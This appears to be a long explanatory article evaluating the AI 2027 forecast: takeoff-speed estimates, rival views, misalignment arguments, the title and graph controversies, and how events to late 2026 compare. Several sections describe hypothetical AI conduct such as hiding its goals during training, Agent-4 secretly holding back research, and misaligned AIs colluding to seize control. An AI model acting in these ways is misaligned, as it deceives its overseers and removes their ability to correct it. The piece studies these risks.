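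The figure of 25 has problems too. When Kokotajlo and Lifland applied the itemised method they used for the coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher, it gave 417. This felt too high to them, so they instead used two estimates based on small surveys, which gave 26 and 24. They were probably right to reject 417, but that result makes the method's answer for the coder less convincing. One survey asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies how fast progress would be with 30 copies of everyone working 30 times as fast. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the current pace.

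Some economic modellers doubt that the feedback would last even if AIs were excellent researchers. Their models depend on r, the number of times the AIs' research ability doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median assumptions imply an r of about 4. Tom Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022 and later 1.2. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI, argued that r is probably near or below 1 after accounting for the computing power and data that experiments need. Even if r started higher, they expected it to drop below 1 before software became ten times more efficient.

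Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that these estimates mostly measure how much less compute a new algorithm needs to match an old AI, and so miss abilities the old algorithm could never have reached. They point out that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without matching the best chess program. This is a reasonable argument for an r above Davidson's, but they concede that the effect is difficult to measure, and none of their evidence supports 4 in particular.

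Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* complained that AI 2027 says too little about which activities make up AI research, and so about what an AI would need to be good at to speed it up 2,500-fold. A later Second Thoughts article noted that, by the AI Futures Project's own estimate, AI's speedup of research was only 17% of what the project had predicted for that point.

By 2026 Lifland's median for takeoff was two years, and he gave about a 20% chance that it would take ten years or longer. He was counting from the Automated Coder, an AI so useful for coding that a company would rather lose its human engineers than stop using it. That is an easier milestone than the superhuman coder, so some of the extra time comes from starting the count earlier. He also expects a faster takeoff if AI automates coding soon, because that would suggest that automating coding didn't take much computing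 power or ingenuity, and the remaining steps may not either. By the same reasoning, someone who expects automated coding later than 2027 should also expect a slower takeoff.

### Factories, offices and a flight to Paris

In the race ending, the economy booms and factories produce a million new robots a month by the end of 2028. Lifland told Filan that the AIs first direct people to build factories, and the robots made there then build more.

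In the same month that AI 2027 came out, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which became its best-known rival. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity or the internet did, and about as gradually. In his *AI as Normal Technology* slides, Narayanan separates four stages: inventing a method, building products with it, the early adoption of those products, and the slower changes people make to take advantage of them. A language model, for example, is a method that can be used to build a product such as an AI code editor. The model's test scores don't show whether anyone will find the product useful, and even if it is useful, a company may need years to reorganise itself around it. Their newsletter of the same name has explained why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

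Even so, the two camps agreed on a lot. At a workshop in July 2025, Larsen, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and found none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement with Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, which Asterisk published that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would spread gradually until it could do virtually everything top humans can, which they called strong AGI. Before then, automating one part of a job would mostly move the bottleneck to another part. They thought AI would probably match experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, yet none would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

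Narayanan and Kapoor also conceded that if someone developed and deployed strong AGI within the decade, the world would not be normal at all and their view would have failed. They don't expect this, because they doubt that strong AGI can be developed in a laboratory. In their view, an AI's capability depends partly on its surroundings, so it would have to learn from use in the real world, which would determine how fast it improved. They expect humans to outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least 50 years. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland think automating AI research would let AIs surpass humans much sooner.

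Slow adoption in hospitals or banks wouldn't by itself refute AI 2027, because its takeoff happens inside a single company that builds the AI and immediately uses it for research. Narayanan and Kapoor's more relevant objection is that the research would run short of something only the outside world can provide. They acknowledged that they would be more likely to be wrong if AIs started improving themselves.

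Alexander drew a similar distinction in Astral Codex Ten between bottlenecks in AI research, such as computing power, and bottlenecks in the wider economy, such as regulation and the time it takes to build a factory. A sceptic who takes both seriously would expect a takeoff that lasts decades. AI 2027 disputes the research bottlenecks, arguing that smarter researchers use computing power more efficiently. Erdil and Barnett argue against treating research as the driver of everything else. They say R&D explains only about 20% of labour productivity growth, while most of the rest comes from giving workers more equipment. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that most of AI's economic value may well come from outside research, but that research could still produce enormous capabilities quickly.

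If robots and factories took ten years to build instead of two, the extinction in the race ending would come later, but humans would still lose control. They lose control in late 2027 because they trust the AI, before it has an industrial base. The AI needs the factories to survive without people. Slower construction would, however, give humans more years to discover what had happened.

### Why Agent-4 wants the wrong things

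Kokotajlo's case for misalignment rests partly on the graders' difficulty in telling honest answers from convincing ones. He also argues that following some principles lowers the AI's score in training. The AI can refuse to threaten users without doing any worse at its work, but it gets less done if it stops to consider whether each task is part of an unethical scheme. Training is therefore more likely to preserve the first habit than the second.

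An AI can also learn the wrong goal when the grading is perfect. Researchers trained a small neural network to find a piece of cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the network went past it to the corner. Going to the corner had scored as well as looking for the cheese, so training did not select for one over the other. Kokotajlo thinks a powerful AI could come to value knowledge or resources in the same way.

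An AI that understands its situation has a reason to perform well in training, even if that means hiding its goals, because doing well is useful for almost any goal.

The intended goals would also have scored well, so training might just as easily produce those. Kokotajlo raises this objection himself and has no firm answer, because nobody can reliably predict which goals a network will learn most easily. He and two co-authors guessed how likely each kind of goal was to feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour. Their figures add up to more than 100% because an AI can have several goals.

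| Goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The written principles | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| High scores in training | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Stand-ins for high scores | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

Even after months of work on the same scenario, Kokotajlo put the probability that the AI would care about its training scores ten times as high as Larsen did. Their argument shows that misalignment is a serious possibility, but they disagree too much about the mechanism for it to show that misalignment is likely. In the Asterisk statement, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that AIs will stay misaligned on the current path, often in ways that tests miss. But they would rely more on other ways of controlling AI, which AI 2027 predicts will fail once AIs are much smarter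 than people.

Filan asked Lifland why Agent-4 manages to align Agent-5 on the first attempt when humans couldn't align Agent-4. Lifland agreed that if the problem is hard for humans, it is probably hard for AIs too. But he said that Agent-4 secretly holds back other research to give itself more time, and puts perhaps 1,000 times as much thought into the problem as human researchers could. He added that it might be easier for an AI to pass on a goal it already has than for humans to instil a new one. Of these reasons, he was most confident about the amount of effort.

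### Would defences improve too?

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in a July 2025 essay that a misaligned superintelligence, assuming for the sake of argument that one existed, would still have trouble killing everyone. Kokotajlo reposted the essay in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). Buterin objected that AI 2027 gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay about where they are now. Yet the scenario's own charts show cures for cancer and ageing by 2029.

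Buterin estimated how far defences could limit the attack with biological weapons. Better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, sensors that immediately told people they were infected by another factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by another 1.5. Together these measures would cut the spread by a factor of 18. Someone with measles infects about 15 others in a population with no immunity, so with these measures each case would infect fewer than one other person on average, and even measles would die out. Constant genetic monitoring of the air would also make it hard for a new virus to infect almost everyone before anyone noticed.

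He was similarly hopeful about hacking and persuasion. Developers with superhuman bug-finders could fix their software before releasing it, and people could have their own AIs to warn them when another AI was manipulating them. His evidence on hacking included a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, but this is weak evidence because he got it from an AI research tool. His argument didn't require perfect defences, though, because an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

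Kokotajlo conceded that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in the story, which AI 2027 kept simple partly to save words. His main reply was to ask who would build the defences. By 2028 in the race ending, he imagines, the leading companies have absorbed or crushed their rivals, and the best AIs are all misaligned and working together. A government that wanted virus filters would have to get them from the same AIs that were attacking it. Even a country whose power stations couldn't be hacked would still face an army of robots.

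Davidson, commenting on the post, thought the AI would find it harder to sabotage the defences than Kokotajlo supposed. He suggested that OpenBrain's staff could ask the AI for its 50 best ideas, ask human experts for theirs, and be suspicious if the AI had missed a good one. Kokotajlo doubted that this would persuade enough people. He said that outside experts could list ways for OpenAI to prevent a concentration of power, and OpenAI might be doing none of the top ten, but few people would take that as proof of bad intentions.

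The argument then turned to what would happen if several companies each had a powerful AI. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, expected misaligned AIs to cooperate against humans and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't make a deal with humans and inform on the rest, since people can back their promises with laws and courts. Finnveden liked the idea of offering such deals but doubted humans would offer enough.

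Buterin makes the bioweapon scene look much less likely. His case is weaker against the earlier part of the plot, in which the AI gains control by being useful and trusted, and his defences depend on someone having a strong AI that isn't on the attacker's side. Crowdfund Insider (2026) reported that in September 2026 he was still optimistic about long-term cybersecurity but saw the transition as the main problem. All of AI 2027 takes place during that transition.

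### One leading company and a stolen model

Kokotajlo told Buterin that he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of one another during the takeoff. Lifland now thinks such a close race is more likely than a single leader, but whether it would last depends on the speed of takeoff. Buterin explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours that if every AI improves exponentially, the ratio between first and second place stays the same, but if they improve faster than exponentially, the leader pulls away.

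In September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so a rival eight weeks behind is eight years behind by ordinary standards. If progress were only five times the ordinary rate, the same gap would equal 40 weeks of ordinary progress. Lifland mentioned that in a fast takeoff the leader could also extend its lead by buying its rivals' chips, which would be more valuable to it than to them, and that the government might pick a favourite. Doubts about the fast takeoff are therefore also reasons to doubt that a single company would dominate.

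Lifland told Filan that a close race would have mixed effects. The public would probably see AIs closer to the companies' best internal ones, and it would be harder for one chief executive or set of written principles to govern everything. But American companies would be racing one another as well as China, with little trust between them. The AIs might also have a wider variety of goals. Steven Veld, whom the AI Futures Project mentored, wrote a scenario with several competing AIs in which one arranges its own theft by China.

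The theft of Agent-2 matters a lot in the original plot because it brings DeepCent close enough to make a long pause risky. If OpenBrain had guarded the model better, the Oversight Committee could have paused for much longer at less risk. Even with the stolen model, China in the story is short of the chips needed to run and improve it. But the dilemma would remain without the theft if several American companies were close together, since any one that paused alone would fall behind. Washington could order all of them to stop, though, which it can't do to a Chinese company.

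Buterin concluded that racing to beat China becomes more dangerous if a single dominant AI is a threat. Kokotajlo agreed that people are too quick to assume that the only way forward is to build such an AI and keep it aligned. He said he wanted countries to govern AGI development together.

### What Kokotajlo and Erdil still disagree about

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published on 27 November 2026, Patel (2026) brought Kokotajlo together with Erdil, who by then worked at Google DeepMind. Patel had expected a debate, but the two agreed on more than he had thought. Both said that civilisation needs a sensible plan for superintelligence. Both also thought the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty might be necessary, so they no longer disagreed much about the rivalry that drives the plot of AI 2027.

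They still disagreed about takeoff. Erdil said they differed mainly on the likelihood of a software-only singularity, in which AIs keep finding better ways to use a fixed supply of chips and data until they have made perhaps ten years of progress in six months. He gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years because he didn't think the evidence justified more. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. He thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027, and expected weaknesses such as needing too much data to disappear quickly afterwards. This is largely the old argument about r, which was still unsettled after a year and a half. But Patel reported that neither man considered the gap between their probabilities huge, since even a 20% chance would be reason enough to prepare.

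Their other important disagreement was about how AIs that vastly outnumber and outthink humans would treat people, and whether it matters that today's AIs mostly seem nice. Kokotajlo's theory of training gives a reason for caution, since an aligned AI and one only pretending to be aligned would both seem nice. This also makes his fear hard to test, because no amount of good behaviour would count strongly against it. Kokotajlo corrected Patel's suggestion that he expected everyone to be dead within a few years, saying that humans will probably lose control to misaligned AIs unless AI companies slow down substantially.

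Patel ended by asking for predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, expected AIs that could beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

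## Did the title and presentation mislead readers?

When AI 2027 came out in April 2025, none of its authors had a median date as early as the year in its title. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The authors disclosed this, but in a place where many readers would never see it.

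### The year in the title

On the front page, Kokotajlo and colleagues call the scenario "our best guess" about what superhuman AI might look like. Anyone who reads that under the title "AI 2027" will naturally conclude that they expect superhuman AI in 2027. They qualified the phrase in their first footnote, where they explained that their medians were somewhat later and that the scenario's timeline was closer to the date they considered most likely. Alexander was more open about this on launch day, when he subtitled his Astral Codex Ten announcement "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

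Headline writers paid little attention to the footnote. In May 2025 the *New York Times* put the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination" on Douthat's (2025) *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. On 22 November, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the main text "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their most likely year, and that their medians had been "somewhat longer". By then the site had been up for more than seven months, and almost a million people had visited it in the first few weeks.

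The team had another reason for keeping the year besides avoiding a rewrite. Lifland told Filan that basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it. One of the co-authors has since explained that the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view and not an average, so Lifland's later median didn't affect the dates. The same co-author said the team did not explicitly consider how well the idea would spread.

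Kokotajlo originally wanted to call the scenario "What 2027 Looks Like", after his 2021 post, but discussions with the team convinced him that the title should be short. Another candidate was "What Superintelligence Looks Like", which he used as an unofficial subtitle. Choosing it as the title might not have done much to avoid misleading readers, since the web address the team had in mind for it, superintelligence2027.com, still included the year.

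There is a reasonable argument for dating a scenario earlier than the median forecast. A step-by-step story can include foreseeable delays but not unforeseen ones, so it will tend to finish early. Similarly, a builder may add up the steps in a kitchen renovation and get eight weeks, but tell the customer to expect twelve because something unforeseen usually goes wrong. Readers, like the customer, need the later date, and a reason to put it in the title is that everyone sees the title, but not everyone sees the rest of the document.

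The choice of 2027 for the story was therefore defensible, and for Kokotajlo the gap was only a year. Putting the year in the title without explaining it in the main text was a predictable mistake, because most people don't distinguish between a most likely year and an expected one. Lifland told Filan that the title contributed to people's focus on the date, and that some were annoyed to learn it wasn't the authors' median. Kokotajlo has said the team wasn't set on the title and would probably have changed it if a respected adviser had objected before the launch.

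### The mismatched graph

The website's expandable box on why AI 2027 forecasts a superhuman coder in early 2027 originally contained a graph of METR's time horizons. A dotted curve bent upwards through the measurements and reached a time horizon of several years by March 2027. Other versions of the graph spread more widely. Alexander published one on his blog and, according to titotal, called the curve "AI 2027's prediction". Kokotajlo tweeted one with new results from OpenAI's models, writing that it was "way too early to call" but that the data seemed consistent with "AI 2027's controversial superexponential prediction".

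The curve didn't come from the forecasting model. titotal noticed that the caption gave a 15% reduction in difficulty with each doubling, while the model used 10%. The curve didn't match the caption either, since its doubling time fell by a third, from about a year and a half (8 seconds to 16) to about a year (16 seconds to 30). Nothing in the published code would draw it, and the authors hadn't labelled it with a forecaster or a method. titotal questioned them for several weeks, and Lifland confirmed that the curve was only "meant to give a rough sense" of the model.

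titotal found other errors too. The website's version put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 30 minutes when it should have been 15. The authors had also left out the two earliest models, which they said had horizons too short to be meaningful, but including them made the curve fit worse. Alexander had labelled a graph of horizons at 50% success as 80%, and corrected it when titotal told him.

Months later the authors discovered a more basic mistake. They had meant each doubling of the time horizon to take 15% less time than the one before, but *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* explains that their code applied the 15% to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm. Doubling a number's logarithm squares the number, so the steps quickly become enormous. The table shows the difference for an AI that starts at 4 seconds, though the exact figures depend on the unit of time.

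| Step | Horizon doubles (intended) | Logarithm doubles (the bug) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 1 | 8 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 2 | 16 seconds | 256 seconds, or about 4 minutes |
| 3 | 32 seconds | 65,536 seconds, or about 18 hours |
| 4 | 64 seconds | About 1.2 million hours |

The team had set the curve to reach a superhuman coder at about the right date for the story, so the bug changed the curve's path more than its end point. Lifland and his colleagues compared the curve containing the bug with simulated futures in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and found it at the edge of the range. It rose faster than most of them in 2025 and reached a similar level by the start of 2027. The curve they had intended to draw was well within the range, though it also rose faster at first than the central one.

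The authors apologised for the bug. They agreed that they should have used a real run of the model or made it clear that the curve wasn't one. Lifland had planned to replace it but ran out of time. They have since added real runs to the graph on the website and noted the edit there.

The AI Futures Project still thinks titotal exaggerated the problem. They point out that the graph's caption described the method they had meant to use and never attributed the curve to the model. They also argue that most people on Twitter had never heard of the model and would have taken the curve for the pace of progress in the story, which is what it was meant to show. That is fair for Twitter, but the text in the box began with the timelines forecast and its prediction, so a careful reader would have assumed that the graph showed the forecast's results.

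Their other defence is that the error made their case look weaker. The faulty curve was higher in 2025 than the model's central run, so OpenAI's new models would have looked even more impressive next to that run. In their words, "we understated our case". This is right about speed, but Kokotajlo had presented the results as consistent with a *superexponential* prediction. The authors now say the results were mostly evidence about how fast horizons were doubling, not about whether the doublings were getting faster. The choice of an accelerating curve was the most disputed part of the forecast, and the graph made it look better supported than it was.

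### Story and research together

titotal has nothing against rough models or speculative stories, and has written a story of that kind. The complaint was about "stapling" the two together and promoting the result on podcasts as rigorous research. A casual reader sees the supplements, the code and the long list of reviewers, and assumes that the dates follow from strong evidence. titotal suspected that this combination was the "secret sauce" that made people treat AI 2027 as a serious project, and had seen people base life decisions on it.

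Alexander had described the same effect approvingly, writing that the supplements turned a cool story into a research-backed contribution. He and titotal disagree about whether the research was good enough to do that.

*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says that its authors did their best not to overclaim. They had written that the scenario was "informed by" trends, war games and expert feedback, not that it followed from them. They had called their task impossible on the scenario's first page and warned in two later boxes that their uncertainty was growing. But they admit that the timelines supplement, which contained the calculations, had no such explicit warning, and they have added one.

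The authors also argue that people familiar with AGI forecasting know how much guesswork goes into it, but those people were a small part of the audience. The authors wanted newcomers to read AI 2027, and a great many did. A newcomer has no way of knowing that a chart with an 80% interval may rest on someone's hunch. The authors concede that they could perhaps have explained this better to other readers.

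There is a similar problem with the reviewers. titotal pointed out that some of the hundreds of people who reviewed the text had seen only parts of it. The authors answered that Gary Marcus, who had said he read a little piece in draft, had been sent the whole website. But reading a little piece isn't checking the forecast, even if he was sent all of it. Yoshua Bengio's endorsement on the front page is also more limited than his fame might suggest. He recommended AI 2027 as a way to notice important questions, and began that sentence with "Nobody has a crystal ball".

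Saffron Huang, who works on the societal impacts of AI, thought the story also obscured the research. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she told interviewer Jessica Dai that the narrative was so smooth that she couldn't tell which evidence supported which claims, or which claims the authors actually endorsed. She disliked the "mixed signals": the authors advertised their forecasting credentials and drew a precise line on a chart, then said that the error bars were huge and anything could happen. She asked why, in that case, they showed people that line and not a completely different one.

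Dai compared the story with her school debates, where her team would argue that passing or not passing some law would lead, step by step, to human extinction. They had research for every step, but the conclusion was still absurd. Her comparison is a good reason not to treat a conclusion as well supported just because the steps leading to it are well footnoted, though it isn't an argument against any particular step in AI 2027.

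Other critics objected to the genre or the mood. Chau's article in *City Journal* dismissed such predictions as apocalyptic. Marcus, as quoted in *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast*, called the document "undeniably vivid" and said that some of its flourishes reminded him of a thriller. Matteo Wong, in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (*Atlantic*, 2025), called the authors "apocalypse-minded researchers". But his summary of the work was more careful than many friendlier ones. He accurately described it as a hypothetical scenario for how AI could become all-powerful by 2027 and go on to extinguish humanity.

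In the essay *AGI: Probably Not 2027*, SE Gyges wrote that almost every important detail of *AI 2027* was wrong. Each step had to happen as the authors expected, so one slower or less impressive development would make everything after it far less likely. Gyges also questioned the authors' credibility. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* includes the argument that someone who left OpenAI over safety probably still shares most of the company's view of which safety concerns are legitimate. That may be true of Kokotajlo, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's view is wrong.

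Nobody has measured how much authority readers gave the charts, so titotal's explanation of the scenario's success is a guess. But the graph's history suggests that few people used the charts as evidence. The graph was on the website for more than half a year, and other versions circulated on a popular blog and on Twitter, before anyone noticed that the formula behind the curve was wrong.

### Could a story about a race help to cause one?

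Huang's main objection was that a prediction this prominent can change what it predicts. Soon after the launch, she tweeted that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately was "highly counterproductive for good outcomes", because readers would come to see the future as something that happens to them. A friend of hers who works in AI safety found AI 2027 depressing and discouraging. She also gave Reboot the example of venture capital, where excitement about a technology brings in so much money that the technology wins the market.

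In a footnote to *AI 2027*, quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, the authors had already denied mixing prediction with recommendation to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, writing that "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". Huang thought a sentence like this didn't belong in a footnote, and she wanted them to point out where people could intervene. She found it bleak that the one decision that matters in the story is a 6–4 committee vote, because this leaves the fate of the universe to a couple of people in a room.

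Kokotajlo replied to Huang on Twitter. By her account, he said that he didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy but doubted that the scenario would have that much influence. He said that recommendations would come later, and would make more sense to people who understood where things were heading by default. He also said that there were "no adults in the room", so a broad public conversation was better than asking a few powerful people to pull strings. Huang told Reboot that this made sense, but that he probably underrated his influence. She asked why the team hadn't waited to publish the scenario with the recommendations, which came out fifteen months later.

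Another version of the worry is about greed rather than despair. *AI 2027 response followup* argues that describing a technology as dangerous always makes it sound valuable too. The companies that build it keep the profits while most of the risk falls on other people, so a warning can work as an advertisement.

Someone who believes all of AI 2027 has little reason to race, because the race ending kills nearly everyone. The danger is that readers will accept that AI will soon be immensely powerful but expect it to do as it is told, and conclude that whoever builds it first will rule the world. AI 2027 has more evidence for AI's power than for its misalignment, which the authors based largely on their prior opinion. Critics have complained that people took the scenario as a warning about losing to China, and they cite Vance's fear of an AI controlled from Beijing, though that fear is older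 than the scenario.

There is no good evidence that AI 2027 made anyone race harder. Gaps in the record make it difficult to credit the scenario with good policy or to blame it for bad policy. The leading companies were also racing already. The front page of AI 2027 cites the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all of whom had predicted AGI within five years. Kokotajlo was probably right that one more forecast would add little to that. But his answer is a little awkward for a group that hoped to change how influential people think about AGI, because a scenario that could persuade them to be careful could also persuade some of them to hurry.

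### The January 2026 headlines

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model with later dates than the old one. Journalists reported this as a change of mind about when humanity might end. The *Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The *Daily Mirror* promised to reveal "exactly how long is left". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) had the subtitle "Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity's End".

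The most serious misreading appeared in Inc. Its article, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), began by stating that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. It then reported that the authors were "going back on their predictions" and that he now expected superintelligence in 2034. Nothing in the scenario supports the first claim. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and in only one of the two endings do the AIs kill almost everyone, in mid-2030.

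The AI Futures Project published a correction that sorted the mistakes into three kinds:

- The *Guardian*, Inc. and the *Mirror* had implied that the authors were once confident that AGI or a similar milestone would arrive in 2027.
- The *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Mirror* had compared the old most likely year with a new date of a different type, which made the change look larger than it was.
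- The same four had attributed Lifland's numbers to Kokotajlo.

Lifland explained to Filan how the last mistake happened. The new model's website opened with Lifland's settings because he was the model's first author. A label next to the graphs identified the settings as his, but journalists attributed them to Kokotajlo, who is better known. The group has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default. Inc.'s figure of 2034 may have come from the same confusion, although the group didn't list Inc. among the outlets that made this mistake.

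The size of the change depends on which dates one compares. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's had moved about three and a half, from 2031 to January 2035. Inc.'s readers saw a jump of about seven years, from April 2027 to 2034.

The journalists were right that the forecasts had become later, but revising a median isn't a retraction, just as a meteorologist retracts nothing by lowering the chance of rain from 60% to 40%. The AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame. It called the comparison of its old most likely year with its new median "wrong, but tricky", because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. A journalist in a hurry who saw the title AI 2027 and a website showing dates in the 2030s could easily conclude that the project had retracted its forecast.

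Critics had also treated later dates as an admission that the forecast was wrong. After Kokotajlo said that his timeline had moved to around 2030, the Marketing AI Institute reported that some sceptics, including Marcus, were claiming victory. Marcus had argued from the start that the doomsday scenario wouldn't come by 2027, but that year hadn't begun, so his prediction was still untested. He also complained that the United States had built national policy around a flawed timeline, though no one has shown that AI 2027 had nearly that much influence.

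After its forecast dates had moved later, the group wrote in April 2026 that progress in AI coding tools looked closer to the pace of the original scenario. By November, Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027.

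## How do events up to late 2026 compare with the scenario?

The most important events in AI 2027 are still to come. Its superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and its committee votes that October. As of December 2026, people can check only the earlier part of the scenario, in which AI improves steadily and begins to help with its own development.

### How the authors graded themselves

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) compared the scenario's first nine months with actual events. For each numerical prediction, they estimated a pace-of-progress multiplier, where 1 means that real progress matched the scenario's pace. If a real company took twelve months to reach a level that a company in the scenario reached in six, the multiplier would be 0.5. Overall, they estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

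The scenario's takeoff runs through 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the actual takeoff to come later still, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they thought companies would add computing power and staff more slowly.

The 65% depends on how the two graders took the average. Averaging all 15 predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. But 7 of the 15 were about computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. To keep those from dominating, the graders preferred to combine the results within each category first. This gave 58% to 66%, which is less favorable to their own scenario.

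In July they added a note that newer data suggested about 75%. A month later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%. They dropped some older predictions from this second grading, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where they had one of their clearest misses, so part of the improvement may come from the change in the list.

The authors more or less expected a score below 100%. On launch day, Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten that readers think of the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning reality would probably be slower.

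*Checking in on AI-2027*, a LessWrong post by someone outside the project, found that everything the scenario had predicted for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, and concluded that reality was about a month behind. Because the end of August was only five months after publication, a one-month delay means that events moved at about 83% of the predicted pace. The post acknowledged that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

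### Hits and misses

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's lead over its American rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
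| Largest training run | Grows steadily | Probably none much larger than GPT-4.5, from February 2025 |

SWE-bench Verified is a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise 13 points from 72%, but it rose only 2.5. Respondents to a survey of predictions for 2025 were also too optimistic. They expected a best score of 88% by the end of the year, and the actual best was 81%. But they underestimated AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two.

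An inaccurate benchmark forecast may be only weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But someone can expect AGI later because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it. Epoch AI identified this view of benchmarks as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize.

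METR's time horizons at 80% reliability grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the 2025 model, chosen from the runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. They grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve that the AI Futures Project originally put on its website. The first comparison is the better test of the forecast, while the second measures growth against what a reader of the website would have expected.

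The descriptive predictions did better. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip, and few people adopted such agents, as in the story. Coding agents were more successful, and by September 2025 Anthropic's Claude Code was earning more than $500 million a year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* points out that some predictions were easy, since companies were already training models on written principles when the scenario came out. The authors had also expected no further incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users provoked them, and they weren't sure whether Grok's "MechaHitler" episode contradicted that prediction.

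One reader commented that the scenario's claims about alignment can't be graded this way, because nobody can yet measure whether an AI is aligned. The score therefore leaves out the plot's most important assumption.

### The speedup of research

The largest shortfall was in how much AI speeds up AI research, which the AI Futures Project put at 17% of the predicted level. Part of this came from the starting estimate, since the project thought in April 2025 that AI was already helping researchers noticeably. METR then published an experiment in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI. The project said it hadn't known about this result when it published the scenario, and that its estimate for late 2025 was now about the same as its original estimate for early 2025.

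The speedup from AI is hard to measure. In a follow-up study, METR (2026) estimated that AI now helped developers from the first study finish tasks 18% faster and new recruits 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thought the true speedup was probably larger, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to join an experiment that might make them work without it.

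Companies' own surveys give much higher figures. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated on average that AI made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what question Anthropic had posed and how long employees had spent answering it. METR had already found that developers' reports of their own speedup can be quite unreliable.

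### China, Washington and jobs

In the scenario, China begins to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* counts this as a miss. Its authors don't claim to be experts on China, but they thought they would have heard by August if the government had merged the country's AI projects and prioritised computing power. They were more satisfied with other details, such as the scenario's placing of China's best models about six months behind America's. An index of benchmark scores put the real gap at about four months, but they thought this estimate was probably too small, since it would have meant China had a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

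OpenBrain also has better security than the real companies. By this point in the story, it can protect itself against criminal hackers and its own disgruntled employees. The authors doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI deserved the same security rating, because neither was yet secure against its own AI agents.

The AI Futures Project considered its forecast of public attention to AI its biggest error. The survey it had chosen showed no increase in how much Americans cared about AI. The group suspected that the survey was a bad measure, because AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier.

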